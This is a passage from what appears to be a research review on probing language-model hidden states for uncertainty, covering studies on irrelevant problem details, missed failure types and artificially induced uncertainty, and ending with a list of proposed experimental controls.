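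The effect has not yet appeared elsewhere. The probe correctly ranked 53% of 253 pairs on school mathematics and 57% of 102 pairs on a related version of Ouro, and both intervals include chance.

Comparing answers to the same question can show that an error predictor is not just measuring difficulty, but it can't show that a signal represents ambiguity or a missing fact. Two answers from the same model to the same prompt share the same ambiguity and the same gaps in knowledge, and differ only because the program picked different tokens. The comparison therefore holds constant the sources of uncertainty that researchers most want to distinguish.

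### Details that should not matter

Matched prompts are another way to keep the difficulty the same. Mishra, Sharma and Kumar (2026), in *Confidence Without Cause*, wrote 155 sets of four physics problems that differ only in an irrelevant detail. In one set, the task is to find the kinetic energy of a 2 kg object moving at 6 m/s in a laboratory with a floor area of 10, 20, 40 or 80 m². A computer algebra program proves that the detail cannot affect the answer.

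Qwen2.5 7B gave the correct answer, 36 joules, every time, but the probability it assigned to this answer was about 2.8 times as high for the smallest floor area as for the largest, a difference of 1.03 nats in log-probability. Mishra and colleagues called a set "sensitive" if the log-probability fell by at least 0.5 nats. Qwen was sensitive to 70 of 140 sets and Llama 3.1 8B to 32, with 25 in common, so sensitivity depends on the model as well as the problem.

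A probe on Qwen's hidden states, taken before it answered, predicted which sets were sensitive with an AUROC of 0.760. A classifier that used only the words in the prompt reached 0.651, and one that used the entropy of the next token, trained on the same labels as the probe, reached 0.727. Mishra and colleagues compared the probe with the entropy classifier on the same resampled sets of problems, and the probe's lead of 0.033 had a 95% interval from −0.074 to 0.141. With 135 sets in this test, they can't tell whether the probe is better than entropy.

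A high score from the sensitivity probe does not by itself show that an irrelevant detail is the problem. A probe trained only to predict whether Qwen would answer correctly identified the sensitive sets slightly better, with an AUROC of 0.766. The two signals are not identical, however, because the sensitivity score still had an AUROC of 0.738 after the researchers removed the part that the correctness probe explained.

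The intervention results are stronger. In 20 sensitive sets, switching off four attention heads in one layer cancelled the fall in confidence and on average reversed it, while random changes of the same size had almost no effect. The probe's direction had a weaker effect. Adding it to the hidden states for stable sets, at twice the probe's normal scale, made only 37% of them sensitive. The directions for two kinds of irrelevant detail were almost at right angles, so the label "sensitive" covers at least two different internal signals.

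These problems also show a weakness in defining a source of uncertainty as the factor whose change would reduce it. By this definition, the floor area is a source, since reducing it from 80 to 10 m² makes the model more confident in the right answer. The floor area does influence the model, but the user has nothing to clarify and a search would not help. A useful diagnosis would have to identify the floor area as a distraction rather than as missing information.

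### Failures that a confidence probe misses

A probe can predict errors well on average and still miss most errors of a particular kind. Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, show this for two Qwen3 models on hard mathematics problems. They took incorrect attempts, restarted the model from many points along the reasoning and counted how often it reached the right answer. This gave three types of failure:

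| Type of failure | Result of restarting the model | Errors missed by the probe (8B model) |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gap | It almost never succeeds, even from the beginning | Within two points of 81% |
| Single-step failure | It can succeed until one step, but not after it | 81% |
| Near miss | It can succeed from every point tested | 47% |

The researchers trained the probe to predict whether the final answer was correct. It counts as missing an error if it gives a wrong answer at least a 50% chance of being right. Its overall AUROC was 0.81, and its probabilities were well calibrated. Overall calibration can be good despite these misses because wrong answers were a minority.

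Near misses are the closest of the three to decoding randomness, as Subhnil and colleagues point out, and capability gaps resemble gaps in knowledge or skill. So the probe gives a clearer warning when another attempt might succeed than when the model cannot solve the problem at all. A system that relied on the probe would often accept an answer when it most needs outside help.

The probe misses more single-step failures than near misses, but length, difficulty, the position of the answer and the model's initial chance of success could all explain the difference. With these factors held constant, the difference was still 12.5 percentage points for the 8B model, but only 3.7 points for the 4B model.

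Two probes on the same hidden states ranked single-step failures and near misses in opposite orders. For the 8B model, the first probe gave a randomly chosen single-step failure a higher score than a randomly chosen near miss 76% of the time. The second probe, which was trained on how often the restarts succeeded, did so only 40% of the time. The probes also differed in other ways, so the labels may not be the only reason for the reversal. Either way, the order depends on the probe's training, so neither result shows whether the model itself is more confident in single-step failures than in near misses.

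The hidden states also added little to what the text showed. A classifier using eleven features of the text, such as how often the model checked its work or went back a step, reached an AUROC of 0.77 for the 8B model. The hidden-state probe beat this by less than 0.05, the minimum lead that Subhnil and colleagues had set in advance for claiming that the probe used internal information. They also trained probes to find the step at which a single-step failure became irreversible. None of ten training runs on the 4B model beat a rule that always guessed the same late point, measured as a fraction of the reasoning's length.

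A classifier trained directly on the type of failure worked better. It used a sparse decomposition of the model's internal activity to distinguish problems with capability gaps from problems with single-step failures, and it beat the best baseline by 0.055 for the 8B model and 0.049 for the 4B model. The gain is small, and the classifier works only after an attempt has failed. Still, the result suggests that internal states contain some information about why a model failed, which a probe trained only on right and wrong answers may not use.

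### Making the model uncertain on purpose

In ordinary data, the questions that make a model uncertain are also the harder and more obscure ones. Researchers could break this link by keeping the questions easy and weakening the model. Hager, Zeng and Andrews (2026), in *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models*, did this in two ways. Dropout sets randomly chosen values in the attention layers to zero. Unlearning trains the model to be less likely to answer selected questions correctly. The researchers trained probes on the weakened models with easy questions, then applied these probes to the original models with hard questions.

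On an undamaged model, probes trained with dropout had better Brier scores than probes trained on the original model in 11 of 12 tests, and probes trained with unlearning did in 10. Probes that had only learned to recognise the damage would be useless on an undamaged model, so these results suggest that artificial uncertainty has something in common with real uncertainty.

Most of the improvement came from better calibration. Dropout lowered the AUROC in six of the 12 tests, and unlearning raised it in only four. For Llama 3.1 8B on a very hard science test called GPQA, dropout improved the Brier score of the probe that ran after the answer from 0.494 to 0.227, but its AUROC fell from 0.685 to 0.624. The model answered 24.7% of these questions correctly, so always reporting 24.7% confidence would give a better Brier score:

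0.247 × 0.753 = 0.186

This requires knowing the model's accuracy in advance. But the comparison shows that a probe can improve greatly just by becoming less confident about everything, without getting better at detecting which answers are wrong.

Hager and colleagues also trained probes to recognise ambiguous questions in AmbigQA and used them to predict errors on the hard tests. The AUROC often fell, and in three of the 12 tests it was below chance. If hidden states contained only one general signal of uncertainty, a probe for ambiguity should have predicted errors reasonably well. The failure is some evidence that ambiguity and missing knowledge are represented differently in a model's hidden states, but the change of format might also explain it, since the hard tests are multiple-choice and AmbigQA is not.

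To separate uncertainty from difficulty more cleanly, researchers could give each easy question to both the intact and the weakened model. The subject, wording and difficulty would then be identical, and a classifier given only the question could do no better than chance at predicting which version would fail. Hager and colleagues did not pair the questions this way, so their probes could still learn which kinds of easy question a weakened model tends to get wrong.

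### Controls for a claim about the source

A method that claims to identify the source of uncertainty has to rule out more alternatives than an error predictor, because it could also be measuring the amount of uncertainty. Suppose that researchers want a probe for ambiguity. Depending on the training questions, they might get one of three different probes:

| Question and model | Probe for the amount of uncertainty | Probe for known facts | Probe for ambiguity |
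|---|---|---|---|
| Clear question, facts known | Low | High | Low |
| Ambiguous question, facts known | High | High | High |
| Clear question, fact missing | High | Low | Low |
| Ambiguous question, facts missing | High | Low | High |

Researchers cannot tell a probe for ambiguity from a probe for the amount of uncertainty if they use only the first two cases, or from a probe for known facts if they use only the middle two. Testing the first three cases distinguishes all three probes, and the fourth shows whether the probe can still detect ambiguity when a fact is also missing.

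For ambiguity, the paired prompts in *U-Space* correspond to the first two cases, so the overlap between its directions may represent the amount of uncertainty.

Filling all four cells requires control over both the question and the model's knowledge. This leads to the following controls:

1. Compare the method with a question-only classifier, the length of the answer, token entropy and a classifier that uses the visible text. Use the same test questions for all of them and report an interval for each difference. For ambiguity, the comparison with a question-only classifier shows whether the internals are needed, not whether the label is right.
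2. Match the questions for total entropy, as Ahdritz and colleagues did. A score that measures only the amount of uncertainty should then be unable to distinguish the sources.
3. Keep the question the same and teach the model the missing fact. Only the signal for missing knowledge should fall, and an unrelated fact should affect neither signal.
4. Keep the model the same and clarify the question without giving away the answer. The signal for ambiguity should fall. If the model still lacks the fact, the signal for missing knowledge should remain. Adding an irrelevant detail, such as a floor area, should change neither signal.
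5. Test the method on subjects, formats and writing styles that were not in its training data. The probe that recognises only medical vocabulary would fail this test as soon as it met an ambiguous question about a drug.
6. Score the named source itself, including cases with both sources and with neither, and report how often the method confuses one source with another. Swapping two labels should make the result worse, unlike in the error-prediction test of *U-Space*.
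7. Strengthen each signal at a realistic level while the model runs. Each should produce its own response, such as a question to the user or a search, and not just hesitation.
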